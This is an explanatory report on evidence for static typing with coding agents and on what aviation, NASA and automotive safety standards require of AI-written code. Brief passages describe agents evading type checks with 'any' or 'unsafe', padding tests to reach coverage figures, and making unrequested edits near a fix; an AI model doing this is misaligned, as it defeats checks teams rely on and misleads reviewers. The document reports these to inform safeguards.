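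Static types helped more when people had to work with somebody else's code. *An Empirical Study of the Influence of Static Type Systems on the Usability of Undocumented Software* (Mayer, Hanenberg and colleagues, 2012) reports an experiment in which 27 people used unfamiliar, undocumented classes. They finished some tasks faster with static types and others more slowly. *An Empirical Study on the Impact of Static Typing on Software Maintainability* (Hanenberg, Kleinschmager and colleagues, 2014) reports a maintenance experiment with 33 people. Types helped them understand undocumented code and fix type errors, but didn't help them fix errors in the program's logic.

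Someone writing a small new program already knows what each function expects, so declaring it mostly adds keystrokes. But someone who has never seen a function can read its declared types instead of working through its code, which would explain the difference. A coding agent starts each session without having seen the project, so it is more like the participants in the later experiments, although it can read code much faster than they could.

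These experiments were small, used short tasks and relied heavily on students. They can't show how types affect a program that many people maintain for ten years.

### Bugs in real projects

Gao, Bird and Barr (2017), in *To Type or Not to Type*, estimated how many real bugs a type checker would have caught. They took 400 bugs that JavaScript projects on GitHub had fixed, went back to the code just before each fix, added type annotations and ran TypeScript and Flow, a similar tool from Facebook. Each tool detected 15 percent of the bugs, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about 11.5 to 18.5 percent.

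The sample contains only bugs that got past the programmer, so it omits those a checker would have flagged within seconds. But Gao and colleagues knew where each bug was when they added the annotations, which may have helped the checkers. The estimate is still a useful guide to what type checking misses. Most bugs that reach a shared codebase are mistakes such as a misunderstood requirement or a wrong formula, in code whose types are correct.

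Comparisons of whole languages have been less reliable. In *A Large Scale Study of Programming Languages and Code Quality in GitHub*, Ray, Posnett and colleagues (2014) compared bug-fixing commits in 729 projects written in 17 languages and found a modest advantage for strong over weak typing and for static over dynamic. Berger, Hollenbeck and colleagues (2019) largely failed to reproduce these results in *On the Impact of Programming Languages on Code Quality*. Some of the files counted as TypeScript were translations of menu text with the same file extension. The original study had also identified bug fixes by keywords, and many of the commits it counted weren't bug fixes. After Berger and colleagues cleaned the data and corrected the statistics, the number of languages with a significant link to bugs fell from eleven to four, and the remaining effects were tiny.

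### Rust in Android

Google has much better data from inside one company. *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) compares Rust with C and C++ in Google's phone operating system. All three languages are statically typed, so the comparison shows what a stricter static language adds, especially Rust's rules about memory, rather than the value of static typing itself.

Memory errors, such as writing past the end of a buffer, let attackers take control of a device. In 2025 they made up less than 20 percent of Android's vulnerabilities for the first time, compared with an industry norm of about 70 percent. Google had found one potential memory vulnerability in Android's roughly 5 million lines of Rust, which it fixed before release. That is 0.2 per million lines, compared with Google's historical figure of about 1,000 for C and C++.

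One case is very little to base a rate on, but chance alone can't explain the gap. Even if the expected number were five or six, the rate would be about 1.1 per million lines, some 900 times lower than for C and C++. The Rust code's youth is a greater worry. Attackers and researchers have had many years to find holes in the old C and C++ code, so the Rust figure will probably rise. About 4 percent of the Rust code is in `unsafe` blocks, where programmers take over some of the compiler's checks, though Vander Stoep reports that this code has been less dangerous than C and C++.

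Rust was also faster to work with. Changes needed about 20 percent fewer revisions than C++ changes of similar size and spent about 25 percent less time in review. Google rolled back medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often as C++ changes.

To make the comparison fairer, Google used only changes by its own Android developers, many of whom write both languages, and grouped the changes by size. But it did not assign the language at random. Teams may choose Rust for new, self-contained components and C++ when they have to alter tangled old code, which would make C++ look slower and riskier even if the compiler made no difference. Early Rust adopters may also be more careful or more skilled. Vander Stoep thinks growing experience with Rust explains much of why review times improved between 2023 and 2024, so a team new to the language may not see the same result at once.

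If even part of the saving in review time comes from the language, that part matters more now that agents can write code faster than people can review it. A reviewer of safe Rust doesn't have to trace which code frees each piece of memory.

### Making a model write well-typed code

Type checking can prevent an AI model from writing a type error. *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models* (Mündler, He and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that checks each token as the model produces it. In one example, a model has written `parseInt(num` in TypeScript, but `parseInt` needs text and `num` is a number. The model's next choice, `, 10)`, would leave the error in place. The system detects that no correctly typed program can begin that way, sets the token's probability to zero and has the model choose again. It accepts `.toString()`, which turns the number into text.

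To do this, the system has to check unfinished code, which an ordinary type checker can't do. The system tracks the types of all names defined so far and searches for a chain of operations that leads from the current type to the required type.

When models generated code without type constraints, 94 percent of compile errors were type errors and 6 percent were syntax errors. Requiring correct types during generation reduced compile errors by 75 percent on one set of short exercises and 52 percent on another. When models wrote new code, the share of programs that passed their tests rose by only 3.5 percent in relative terms, because most programs already compiled without the constraint and a program with correct types can still compute the wrong answer. When models repaired code that didn't compile, the share rose by 37 percent. Generation took about 40 to 50 percent longer with the constraint.

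The models Mündler and colleagues tested, with 2 to 34 billion parameters, are now old and small. The method also needs the model's probabilities for every possible next token, which companies that sell access to the strongest models don't normally supply. An agent can get much of the benefit more simply by compiling its code, reading the errors and trying again.

### Compiler errors as feedback

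*Inference Economics of Enterprise Coding Agents* (2026) gives some evidence that such feedback helps in ordinary project work. After a company replaced a cloud model with a weaker one on its own machines, the share of commits that fixed earlier mistakes rose from 48 to 87 percent in Python and from 42 to 63 percent in TypeScript. The study attributes the smaller rise in TypeScript to the compiler, which reported some of the weaker model's errors while the agent was still working, whereas wrong assumptions in Python came out only in tests or when the program ran.

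The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. The data come from one project, with only 79 TypeScript commits in the second period, and the gap between the languages was not significant in either period alone. The Python and TypeScript code probably also did different jobs.

Developers seem to be moving towards typed languages. In August 2025, TypeScript passed Python and JavaScript to become the most used language on GitHub. It gained more than a million contributors in a year, compared with about 850,000 for Python, according to GitHub's *What the fastest-growing tools reveal about how software is being built*. GitHub's *How AI is reshaping developer choice (and Octoverse data proves it)* presents TypeScript's rise as a sign that AI is changing which languages people pick. *Agentic Very Much! Adoption of Coding Agent in New GitHub Projects* (2026) reports that Rust is also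 far more common than Java in new projects that use agents, and calls Rust a very good language for agents because its checks give them rich feedback.

That is an opinion, and popularity can't confirm it. Many tools for building websites now create TypeScript projects by default, so people may get types without having chosen them. GitHub also reports that the use of shell scripting in AI-generated projects grew by 206 percent in a year, even though Bash, the usual shell language, has almost no types. GitHub's *TypeScript, Python, and the AI feedback loop changing software development* attributes this growth to AI making unpleasant languages tolerable. Agents could be making strict languages more popular in the same way, by removing the annoyance of using them, even if types don't make agents any better.

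### What strict languages cost an agent

The most careful test so far is *The Best Programming Language for Tokenmaxxing* (Wu, Anderson and Guha, 2026). It gave five models the same 100 programming contest problems in Python, Java, Rust and OCaml, a strict language used mostly in research and finance. The models worked as agents that could see and run all the tests. The table compares the number of tokens each model produced with the number it produced for the same problems in Python. An asterisk marks a difference that could be due to chance.

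| Model | Java | Rust | OCaml |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 1.30 | 1.36 | 1.30 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.18 | 1.16 | 1.28 |
| GLM-5.2 | 1.34 | 1.57 | 1.54 |
| Qwen3.6 | 1.21 | 1.20 | 1.69 |
| Gemma 4 | 0.85* | 1.07* | 1.44 |

The choice of language made little difference to how many problems the models solved, except for Gemma in OCaml. GPT-5.5 solved all 100 problems in Python and 98 in Rust. Models have become better at writing Rust. In early 2025, between 18 and 39 percent of the Rust programs written by three leading models didn't compile, according to a test cited by Mündler and colleagues. But that test used different tasks, and Wu and colleagues' agents could correct their mistakes.

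Scarce training data is one possible reason for the extra tokens. A large public collection of code contains about 200 gigabytes each of Python and Java, but only 12 of Rust and even less OCaml. Compiler errors help a model only if it can interpret them, and unfamiliarity with OCaml was clearly a problem for Gemma, one of the two smallest models. It solved 62 OCaml problems, compared with 82 to 86 in the other languages, and 92 percent of its failed OCaml attempts didn't compile. On one problem it repeated the same type errors 14 times, sometimes writing an identical program. It got past them only after it identified the specific OCaml error, and then its original method passed every test.

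The scarcity of public code explains much less for GPT-5.5, because Java took almost as many extra tokens as Rust despite having as much public code as Python. GPT-5.5 typically produced 191 more tokens in Rust than in Python. Some of that difference may come from longer programs, since finished Rust programs from three of the other models were 113 tokens longer than Python ones.

Strong models can also work around an unfamiliar language by solving the problem in Python first. GPT-5.5 ran some Python on 27 percent of the OCaml problems and 19 percent of the Rust ones. Sonnet spent 23 turns exploring one problem in Python, then wrote an OCaml program that passed all 42 tests on the first attempt. *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (2026) studies how agents cope with obscure languages invented as jokes or puzzles, such as Befunge-98 and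 Shakespeare.

Using Rust instead of Python added less than ten cents to the cost of an average problem for GPT-5.5, whose 400 runs cost about $100 in total. Sonnet's total bill was lower in Rust. It used about 4,500 tokens per solved problem in Rust and 6,100 in Python, because a few hard problems took it a very long time in Python.

Slower builds did not matter in this experiment either. GPT-5.5 typically took 19 seconds in Rust and 18 in Python. But contest programs are tiny, and a large Rust project can take minutes to build. An agent that compiles after every edit would face that delay repeatedly, though Rust has a faster command that checks types without producing a finished program.

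Types also help least on contest problems, because the programs are new and short and the tests already show the agent whether its answer is right. In Hanenberg's experiments, the benefits appeared when people used or maintained code they didn't know, and nobody has yet run a comparable experiment with agents. The claim that agents make strict languages easy to write is therefore well supported for widely used languages and strong models, but there is much weaker evidence that types make agents' work more reliable.

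Agents can also get past the checker without fixing the problem, for example by marking a value `any` in TypeScript or putting code in an `unsafe` block in Rust. The code then compiles, but without the protection the team chose the language for. A team can have its build reject new uses of these escapes unless a person approves them.

### Ada and Rust in safety-critical work

Much safety-critical software is written in C, which programmers make safer with restrictions such as the MISRA rules. Ada, commissioned by the US Department of Defense and first standardized in 1983, was designed for this kind of work. An Ada programmer can declare that a pump's flow rate lies between 0 and 999 millilitres an hour. If a calculation produces 1,200, the program raises an error instead of passing the value to the motor. The check happens while the pump is running, so engineers still have to decide what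 the pump should do when the error occurs. SPARK, a subset of Ada, lets them prove in advance that the error can't occur.

Agents may find Ada harder than Rust, because much less Ada code is public and a lot of the best is in private aerospace projects. OCaml is probably a closer comparison to Ada than Rust is, and the strongest models did well in OCaml while the small ones struggled. This could matter to a defence or medical company that runs a small model on its own machines to keep its code secret.

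Rust came to safety-critical work later, partly because it had no qualified compiler. A faulty compiler can turn correct source code into wrong machine code, so teams need evidence that they can trust the compiler. In 2023, the inspection company TÜV SÜD qualified Ferrocene, a version of the Rust compiler from the Berlin company Ferrous Systems, for work up to the strictest safety levels in cars (ASIL D) and industry (SIL 4).

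Android's results may not fully apply to safety-critical software. Safety-critical C programs often reserve all their memory at start-up, which already prevents some of the errors that Rust rules out. Rust also normally halts a task that tries to read outside an array, which protects a phone from an attacker but could leave a driver without power steering.

Ferrocene's qualification covers particular versions of the compiler and particular processors, but not the thousands of free libraries that Rust programmers, and the models trained on their code, routinely use. If an agent imports one of these libraries, the code may compile without warnings, but the team still has to show that the library is fit for a brake controller or have the agent write the function without it.

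## What aviation rules require of code, whoever writes it

Aviation regulators have asked for evidence about software for decades. The main standard, DO-178, first came out in 1982. The American standards body RTCA published the current version, DO-178C, in December 2011, and its European counterpart EUROCAE publishes an equivalent text as ED-12C. DO-178C lists objectives that the requirements, code and tests must meet, and it has no rule about who or what may write the code. A company that used a coding agent would have to meet the same objectives as a company whose programmers wrote every line.

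### Legal standing

The law requires aircraft systems to do their job without creating unacceptable hazards, but leaves open how a manufacturer shows this. DO-178C is not itself law. *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017), a US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) circular better known as AC 20-115D, calls DO-178C "an acceptable means, but not the only means" of compliance. A company that chooses DO-178C must follow it in all applicable respects. The FAA still lists the circular as active.

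The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) takes the same position in *AMC 20-115D* (2017), under which a company may use another method if it gives an equivalent level of software safety and EASA approves it for that product. Some military regulators have adopted DO-178C too. Australia's defence aviation authority, DASA, treats it as the way to achieve software assurance and warns that other standards may need tailoring.

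A company could therefore propose its own way of showing that AI-written code is safe. But it would have to persuade the regulator that the code is as safe as code developed under DO-178C, and most companies would probably find it easier to use DO-178C.

The circular also allows firms with processes approved under the older DO-178B to keep using them for new software, but only if they make no significant changes to those processes or to the development environment. Bringing in a coding agent looks like such a change, so a firm that did so might have to move its whole process to DO-178C. Switching editors probably would not require that move.

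### Five levels

DO-178C calls the integrity level the software level, and the objectives depend on it. The table gives the usual count of objectives in DO-178C's annex. Older guides often give 66 for Level A, the DO-178B figure.

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | Of these, with independence | Code structure that tests must cover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic: many deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 71 | 30 | Statements, decisions and MC/DC |
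| B | Hazardous: serious or fatal injury to a few people | 69 | 18 | Statements and decisions |
| C | Major: much heavier crew workload, possible injuries | 62 | 5 | Statements |
| D | Minor: slightly heavier workload, some inconvenience | 26 | 2 | None |
| E | No effect on safety | 0 | 0 | None |

The number of objectives changes little from Level A to Level C, then drops sharply at Level D. From Level C upwards, somebody has to check the source code. At Level D, nobody has to read it or write detailed design requirements, but the team must test the finished program against its main requirements and keep its records in order. The FAA's circular doesn't count Level D source code as part of the approved design. A team could therefore let an agent write a Level D function and never look at the code, if the program passed its tests.

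### One requirement from aircraft to test

Ground spoilers are panels on top of the wing that rise after landing to destroy lift and put weight on the wheels. If they rose just before landing, the aircraft could drop out of the air, so assume that the software controlling them is Level A. In this invented and much simplified example, one requirement passes through seven stages:

1. System requirement. The spoilers shall extend automatically after touchdown and shall never extend in flight.
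2. High-level requirement. The software shall extend the spoilers when the aircraft is on the ground with its thrust levers at idle, or when a mechanic has selected test mode.
3. Low-level requirement. Every 20 milliseconds, the software shall set `Extend` to true if `On_Ground` and `Levers_Idle` are both true or `Test_Mode` is true, and otherwise to false. A programmer should be able to write the code from this without further information.
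4. Code. In Ada, one line is enough:

```ada
Extend := (On_Ground and Levers_Idle) or Test_Mode;
```

5. Review. Reviewers compare each layer with the one above: the high-level requirement with the system requirement, the low-level with the high-level, and the code with the low-level.
6. Test. Engineers write tests from the requirements, not from the code, and run them on the compiled program. They also try abnormal inputs, such as a failed wheel sensor.
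7. Coverage. A tool records which parts of the code the tests exercised, and the team must explain any gap.

Each item is linked to the item above it and the items below it, which helps a team find requirements that nobody has implemented and code that nobody asked for. *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues, 2001) says verification has to show that the software does what was intended and avoids "unintended function". If an agent adds a convenience that no requirement covers, the team must either delete it, or write a requirement for it and have the safety engineers assess its effect.

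The example contains a mistake that can let the spoilers extend in flight if a mechanic leaves test mode on and the aircraft takes off. The code matches the low-level requirement, which matches the high-level one, so a reviewer who compares only those three would approve them all. The mistake was introduced between stages 1 and 2, and the reviewer who compares those two should catch it.

### MC/DC, worked through

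The strictest coverage measure is modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), which DO-178C requires only at Level A. A decision is a whole true-or-false expression, such as the right-hand side of the line above. Its conditions are the separate parts, here `On_Ground` (A), `Levers_Idle` (B) and `Test_Mode` (C). To reach MC/DC, the tests must use every entry and exit point in the program, make every decision and condition come out both true and false, and show that each condition can change the decision's outcome by itself.

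Three conditions allow eight combinations. For (A and B) or C, four are enough:

| Test | On ground (A) | Levers idle (B) | Test mode (C) | (A and B) or C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TTF | True | True | False | True |
| FTF | False | True | False | False |
| TFF | True | False | False | False |
| TFT | True | False | True | True |

- TTF and FTF differ only in A, and the outcome changes, so A matters.
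- TTF and TFF differ only in B, and the outcome changes, so B matters.
- TFF and TFT differ only in C, and the outcome changes, so C matters.

In general, a decision with n conditions needs at least n + 1 tests for MC/DC and 2ⁿ to cover every combination. Ten conditions would need at least 11 tests instead of 1,024. NASA's software engineering handbook explains that running every combination is often impractical, and that MC/DC gives the smallest meaningful set of tests.

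Suppose the programmer types `or` instead of the line's `and`. The tests TTF and FFF would both still pass, and they would satisfy Level B, which requires only that the decision come out both true and false. At Level A the team would also have to show either that B can change the outcome when A and C are false or that A can when B and C are false. In either case, the spoilers would extend in one of the tests when they shouldn't, so that test would fail and expose the error.

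MC/DC doesn't expose the mistake about test mode, though. The corrected line would be `On_Ground and (Levers_Idle or Test_Mode)`, so that nothing extends in the air. The four tests give the same results for the corrected and faulty lines, and reach full MC/DC on both. The lines differ only for FTT and FFT, where the aircraft is flying in test mode, and the four tests include neither combination. A tester who went back to "never extend in flight" would try one of them at once, but one who worked only from the high-level requirement or the code might not.

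Coverage also can't reveal missing code. If the programmer had left out `Levers_Idle`, the tool would have no such condition to measure. The tests must therefore come from the requirements, with coverage as a check on how thorough they were. Hayhurst and colleagues, who worked for NASA, the FAA, Boeing and an avionics maker, explain that people relied on coverage because nobody had found an objective test measure of software quality. An agent can easily generate inputs until the coverage tool reports 100 percent, but under DO-178C that result doesn't count unless each test checks a requirement.

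### Checks that need someone other than the author

For some objectives, DO-178C requires independence, meaning that someone other than the developer of an item must verify it. At Levels A and B, an independent verifier must check that each layer of requirements is accurate and complies with the layer above, that the code complies with its low-level requirements, and that the tests cover the code's structure. Level A adds further independent checks, including whether the test procedures and their results are correct. Tests of low-level requirements don't count as independent if the programmer who wrote the code for those requirements also wrote the tests.

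At Levels C and D, only quality assurance, which checks that the team followed its own plans, must be independent. An engineer may review their own Level C code.

DO-178C dates from 2011 and doesn't settle who counts as the developer of code written by an AI agent. Even if the agent is counted as the author, an engineer who wrote its instructions may not be an independent reviewer, because they will tend to read the code as doing what they intended. A cautious company would treat the engineer and the agent together as the developer, and have a second engineer do the review.

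An AI reviewer doesn't solve this problem. DO-178C lets a tool do the work of an independent person, but if nobody checks the tool's output, the company has to qualify the tool. Using the same model to write the requirement, the code and the tests is even worse, because if it misreads "never extend in flight" once, all three may contain the same error and still be consistent.

### Tool qualification

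Almost every aviation project uses tools that could introduce or miss an error. Under DO-178C, a company must qualify a tool if it uses the tool to skip, shorten or automate a required step and nobody verifies the output. DO-330, a companion standard, sets out how. It has five tool qualification levels (TQL), with TQL-1 the strictest. The level depends on the software and on what the tool could do wrong, as the FAA's circular shows:

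| Software level | Tool could put an error into the flying code | Tool could miss an error, and the team drops other checks because of it | Tool could only miss an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | TQL-1 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 |
| B | TQL-2 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 |
| C | TQL-3 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| D | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

A code generator therefore needs TQL-1 if its output goes into Level A software unchecked. Its makers have to develop it about as rigorously as Level A software, with requirements, reviews, tests, and MC/DC on its code.

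Some generators have reached this level. The best known is part of SCADE, an engineering tool in which people draw a control function as connected blocks. The generator turns the drawing into C. Because the generator is qualified, engineers check the drawing and can skip most checks of whether the C matches it. Airbus used SCADE for flight control software on the A380, which entered service in 2007. Neither machine-written flight code nor the practice of leaving it unread is new.

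### Why a language model does not fit

Language models and SCADE's generator both produce code, but DO-330 was written for tools like SCADE's generator. A company that tried to qualify a language model to TQL-1 would have difficulty with almost every step.

An AI coding tool would first need a specification of the correct output for every permitted input. A SCADE drawing has an exact meaning, so the generated C either matches it or doesn't, whereas two engineers could read the same English request differently and disagree about whether the resulting code is right.

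Next, the company would have to trace the tool's inner workings to that specification. A generator has a rule for each kind of block, which a person can read and test. A language model has billions of numbers set by training, and none of them implements a requirement. The FAA's 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* describes the same difficulty for AI on board aircraft. Conventional methods assume that a designer can explain every aspect of the design, which is difficult when the system learned its task.

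Structural coverage would be easy to achieve but worthless, because it wouldn't show how a model responds to prompts that weren't tested. The program that runs the model does much the same arithmetic for every prompt, so a handful of prompts could execute nearly all of its code.

The company would also have to keep the tool unchanged. If a qualified tool or the environment it runs in changes, the company has to analyse the effects and may have to verify the tool again. AI companies replace their models every few months, and an agent's behaviour also depends on its harness, its instructions and the files it happens to read.

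People in the industry often stress randomness instead. In a talk to engineers who want to use Linux in safety-critical systems, Charrier (2026), in *AI-Based Tooling*, argued that AI results are always approximate and probabilistic, which doesn't suit a qualification process built on predictability. Charrier works for Wind River, which sells operating systems for aircraft. Randomness is probably the smallest obstacle, because a company can run a fixed model on its own machines with the random choices switched off and get nearly or exactly repeatable output. This doesn't make the model any safer if it repeats the same wrong answer.

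The rules are less strict for AI used as a checker. To qualify a tool to TQL-5, a company mainly has to state what the tool should detect and show by testing that it does, without exposing the tool's design. This might work for a narrow task, such as finding requirements that have no test. It currently looks hopeless for general code review, because even the best AI reviewer in Shen and colleagues' experiment accepted many wrong patches.

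### The route that remains

A company doesn't have to qualify a tool if it verifies everything the tool produces. It can treat the agent's output as a draft from a programmer it doesn't trust, and carry out every review, test and coverage check that the software's level requires. EASA applied this principle to AI in a paper for a September 2026 conference of aviation authorities, writing that AI tools may not need qualification if their outputs are "fully and independently verified" (EASA, 2026). If people rely on unchecked output for safety-related work, EASA wants the company to qualify the tool as strictly as the risk requires.

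*What Is DO-178C?*, a guide by the requirements-software maker Jama Software, describes a shift over the years from prescribing how people should work to setting objectives for the result. DO-178C requires review even of a brilliant programmer's code, and it lets a careless programmer contribute code that passes every check. Companies already treat most programmers this way.

But the route saves time only in writing the code, since checking it takes at least as much work as before. Changes to approved software can add to that work. The FAA's circular requires an analysis of what each change affects and which checks the team has to repeat. Agents often tidy up nearby code while fixing a fault, and at Level A every tidied line may need another review and test. A team would benefit from forbidding such edits.

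Writing the requirements after the code is another trap, because requirements derived from code describe what it does, including its faults. An AI tool that worked backwards from the faulty spoiler line would write that the spoilers extend whenever test mode is on, and the code would then comply with its requirement and pass its tests. Charrier says AI can usefully read existing code, work out its intended function and write the matching requirements. That may help with old software whose documents are missing.

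The most promising way to reduce the checking is to leave the tool that writes the code untrusted and qualify a much simpler program that checks its output. Aviation companies already do this with ordinary code generators. Simulink, a widely used design tool, has a separate program that compares the generated C code with the original model, and a company can qualify that program instead of the more complex generator. For AI-written code, the checker could be a program that verifies mathematical proofs.

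### Formal proof is allowed but not compulsory

DO-333, the formal methods supplement to DO-178C, covers using mathematical proof as evidence. The FAA's circular recognises it alongside supplements on model-based development and object-oriented programming. A company needs DO-333 only if it chooses to use formal methods, and must use the supplement together with DO-178C.

Under DO-333, proof may replace some reviews and some tests. Airbus, for example, has used proof in place of certain unit tests. If a company proves that code meets a low-level requirement for every permitted input, it doesn't have to test that requirement with chosen inputs. It must then show in other ways what structural coverage would have shown, for instance that the requirements are complete and the program contains no extra code. Some tests are still necessary, because a proof about source code doesn't show that the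 compiled program works on the aircraft's computer.

The proof tool needs qualification if the team drops other checks because of it. At Level A this means TQL-4, or TQL-5 if the proof replaces only the check it automates. Both levels are far easier to meet than TQL-1.

AdaCore's *AI Code Generation for Safety-Critical Software* describes such a product, GNAT Foundry, which combines AI-written code with proof in SPARK, the provable subset of Ada, and links the code to its requirements. AdaCore sells SPARK tools, so it has a commercial interest in the idea, but pairing AI-written code with proof still fits the rules better than trying to qualify the model. This approach would not have prevented the spoiler problem, because the proof would have confirmed that the code met the faulty requirement.

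### What regulators and industry groups have said since 2025

EASA has gone furthest towards a policy on AI as a development tool. In November 2025, Waller presented *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, which showed "trustworthy AI tools" as separate work from the agency's rulemaking on AI in aircraft. The September 2026 paper then stated the principle about verified outputs and left the details to each field of aviation. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reports that EASA is moving towards domain-specific requirements and that a meeting in Cologne in September included demonstrations of AI systems for certification work.

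In its roadmap, the FAA favours using AI in system development and testing, but insists that AI is a tool and can't be accountable for anything, so responsibility stays with the designer. Two later statements concern the FAA's own staff. AIN (2025) reported in June that an interim policy forbids them to cite generative AI as direct evidence or authority for a decision. *Bedford* (Daleo, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the FAA's administrator, Bryan Bedford, described certification projects as a possible use of AI at the agency. Neither statement changes what a manufacturer has to supply, but together they suggest that an FAA engineer might one day use AI to sort through a manufacturer's evidence and would still have to base any approval on the evidence itself.

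The standards bodies are moving slowly. RTCA's *Program Management Committee Meeting Summary* (2026) records that in December 2025 the committee accepted a list of requested changes to DO-330 and two related documents, and approved a plan for revising them. A month earlier, RTCA had held a workshop on AI for members, which the FAA missed because of the US government shutdown. RTCA had also met SAE International, another standards body, to avoid duplicating work on AI. At the December meeting, a member asked whether ready-made commercial software could be used at Levels A and B. The FAA's representative wanted to see the finished guidance and how industry used it before deciding. Regulators therefore haven't settled whether a person can import a free library into Level A code, and an AI agent that did so would raise the same question.

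EUROCAE's working group page, *WG-117*, gives 30 June 2029 as the target date for the revised DO-330. Charrier concluded that people must stay in the loop until somebody updates the qualification standard. If both are right, people will have to stay in the loop for at least another two and a half years, and neither RTCA's summary nor EUROCAE's page lists AI among the planned changes. Other industries may have a standard for qualifying AI tools sooner. ELISA's *AI-based Tooling* (2026), a set of slides from the same workshop as Charrier's talk, points to a draft international standard, ISO 22440, with an appendix on classifying and qualifying such tools.

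### AI on board is a separate matter

Most of what aviation bodies publish about AI concerns machine learning that runs in the aircraft, for instance to recognise a runway from camera images. The main standard being prepared for such systems is ARP6983, or ED-324 in Europe. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) describes it as guidance for systems "implemented with machine learning". According to the ELISA slides, publication was planned for the end of 2026.

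EASA's proposed specifications on AI trustworthiness, from November 2025, and its latest concept paper both belong to this strand. The concept paper extends to operations with no person present, and EASA opened it for comment until August 2026. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, compares the European and American approaches to the same problem.

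None of this applies to a spoiler controller just because an agent wrote its code, since the model isn't installed on the aircraft. ED-324 is therefore the wrong standard to cite for such code, and it won't settle whether agents may write it.

### NASA's rules

The 2022 version of NASA's software requirements, NPR 7150.2, is stricter than DO-178C in some respects. It requires full MC/DC for every safety-critical component. It also limits each such component's cyclomatic complexity, roughly the number of separate paths through the code, to 15 unless somebody with authority approves an exception. Agents that write tangled code would quickly exceed that limit.

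NASA also has an explicit rule for automatically generated code. A project must verify the tool that generates the code, limit where the code may be used, and control any later manual changes to it. It must also check the code by the same standards and processes as handwritten code. NASA wrote the rule with conventional generators in mind, but its wording also covers coding agents.

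## What the rules for cars, medical devices and railways require

Like DO-178C, the main safety standards for cars, medical devices, trains and industrial plant don't forbid code written by an AI agent. They differ in how they grade functions, how much checking they leave to the manufacturer's judgement, and when they let a team rely on a tool.

### How a car function gets its ASIL

Carmakers use ISO 26262, which came out in 2011 and had its last full revision in 2018. Engineers list the ways a function could go wrong and rate each dangerous event on three scales:

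- Severity runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (injuries that people may not survive).
- Exposure runs from E0 to E4. E2 means that the driving situation takes up less than 1 percent of operating time, and E4 more than 10 percent.
- Controllability runs from C0 to C3. At C2, at least 90 percent of drivers could avoid the harm, and at C3 fewer could.

A table in the standard converts the three ratings into an ASIL. Adding the digits gives the same result. A total of 10 means ASIL D, 9 means C, 8 means B and 7 means A. If the total is lower or any rating is zero, ordinary quality management is enough.

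Automatic emergency braking shows how this works. The ratings below are illustrative, and a carmaker's own engineers might choose others.

| Failure | Severity | Exposure | Controllability | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full braking for no reason on a busy motorway | S3 | E4 | C3 | ASIL D |
| The same, but a limiter soon releases the brakes | S2 | E4 | C2 | ASIL B |
| No braking when the car ahead stops suddenly | S3 | E2 | C2 | ASIL A |

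Braking for no reason gets a higher grade than failing to brake, because the driver behind may have no time to react, whereas the car's own driver is still supposed to be watching the road and can press the pedal if the system fails to brake. *RISC-V Functional Safety for Autonomous Automotive Systems* (Andreasyan, Struve and colleagues, 2026) also treats an emergency braking unit as ASIL D.

With the limiter, the main braking software only has to meet ASIL B, but the limiter has to meet ASIL D. A company could therefore let an agent draft the large, complicated part and concentrate its strictest checks on a limiter of perhaps a few dozen lines. This works only if the two parts can't interfere with each other. Without such protection, an agent's faulty infotainment code could also overwrite the limiter's memory. AbsInt, which sells static analysis tools, points to a clause under which all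 the software in a unit must meet the highest ASIL present unless the team shows that the parts can safely coexist.

### Inspection, analysis and proof at each ASIL

ISO 26262 grades verification methods as highly recommended (++), recommended (+) or neither (o). Most rows below come from a guide by Black Duck, a maker of code analysis tools. The last row comes from the standard's separate table on structural coverage.

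| Method | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walk-through, led by the author | ++ | + | o | o |
| Inspection, with a set procedure | + | ++ | ++ | ++ |
| Static code analysis | ++ | ++ | ++ | ++ |
| Control flow and data flow analysis | + | + | ++ | ++ |
| Formal verification | o | o | + | + |
| Tests based on requirements | ++ | ++ | ++ | ++ |
| Fault injection tests | + | + | + | ++ |
| MC/DC | + | + | + | ++ |

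Formal verification is therefore only "recommended" even at ASIL D, the same grade that pair programming gets at every level. Inspection isn't compulsory either, because the standard treats these methods as alternatives, and a team must choose a suitable combination and justify it. But a team that skipped inspection at ASIL D would need a very good substitute, and would have to convince a safety assessor from outside the department that developed the software that it was adequate.

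As in aviation, proof can replace some other checks. NVIDIA's *Traceability to ISO 26262* describes a process for writing car software in Ada and SPARK, in which engineers don't test requirements they have formally proved. Only code without a proof has to keep its cyclomatic complexity to 10 or less, and its author can exceed that limit by justifying the excess. At ASIL D, engineers can justify a gap in test coverage only with a proof.

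In this process, at least two people review every change, and engineers confirm by hand that the requirements are complete and correct. NVIDIA also specifies that people write the implementation manually, with no automatic generation. A team that wanted an agent to write it would have to revise that part of the argument.

### Tool confidence levels

ISO 26262 decides how far a team may trust a tool by asking whether the tool could introduce an error or fail to detect one, and how likely the team is to prevent or catch that error. The answers give a tool confidence level (TCL). Despite the name, a higher level means that the tool needs more evidence. A tool that can't affect safety is TCL1. For the others, the level depends on the checks around them, so the same AI assistant can end up at any of the three:

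| How the team uses the assistant | Chance of catching its errors | Level |
|---|---|---|
| It drafts code, and people inspect, analyse and test all of it | High | TCL1 |
| It drafts code, which people test fully but only partly read | Medium | TCL2 |
| It writes both the code and the tests, and nobody checks either | Low | TCL3 |
| It reviews code in place of a person, with few later checks | Low | TCL3 |

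A TCL1 tool needs no qualification. For TCL2 and TCL3 tools used at ASIL D, ISO 26262 highly recommends validating the tool or developing it to a safety standard. It gives less weight at ASIL D to a good record in earlier projects, and such a record would be hard to establish for an AI assistant if its model changed every few months.

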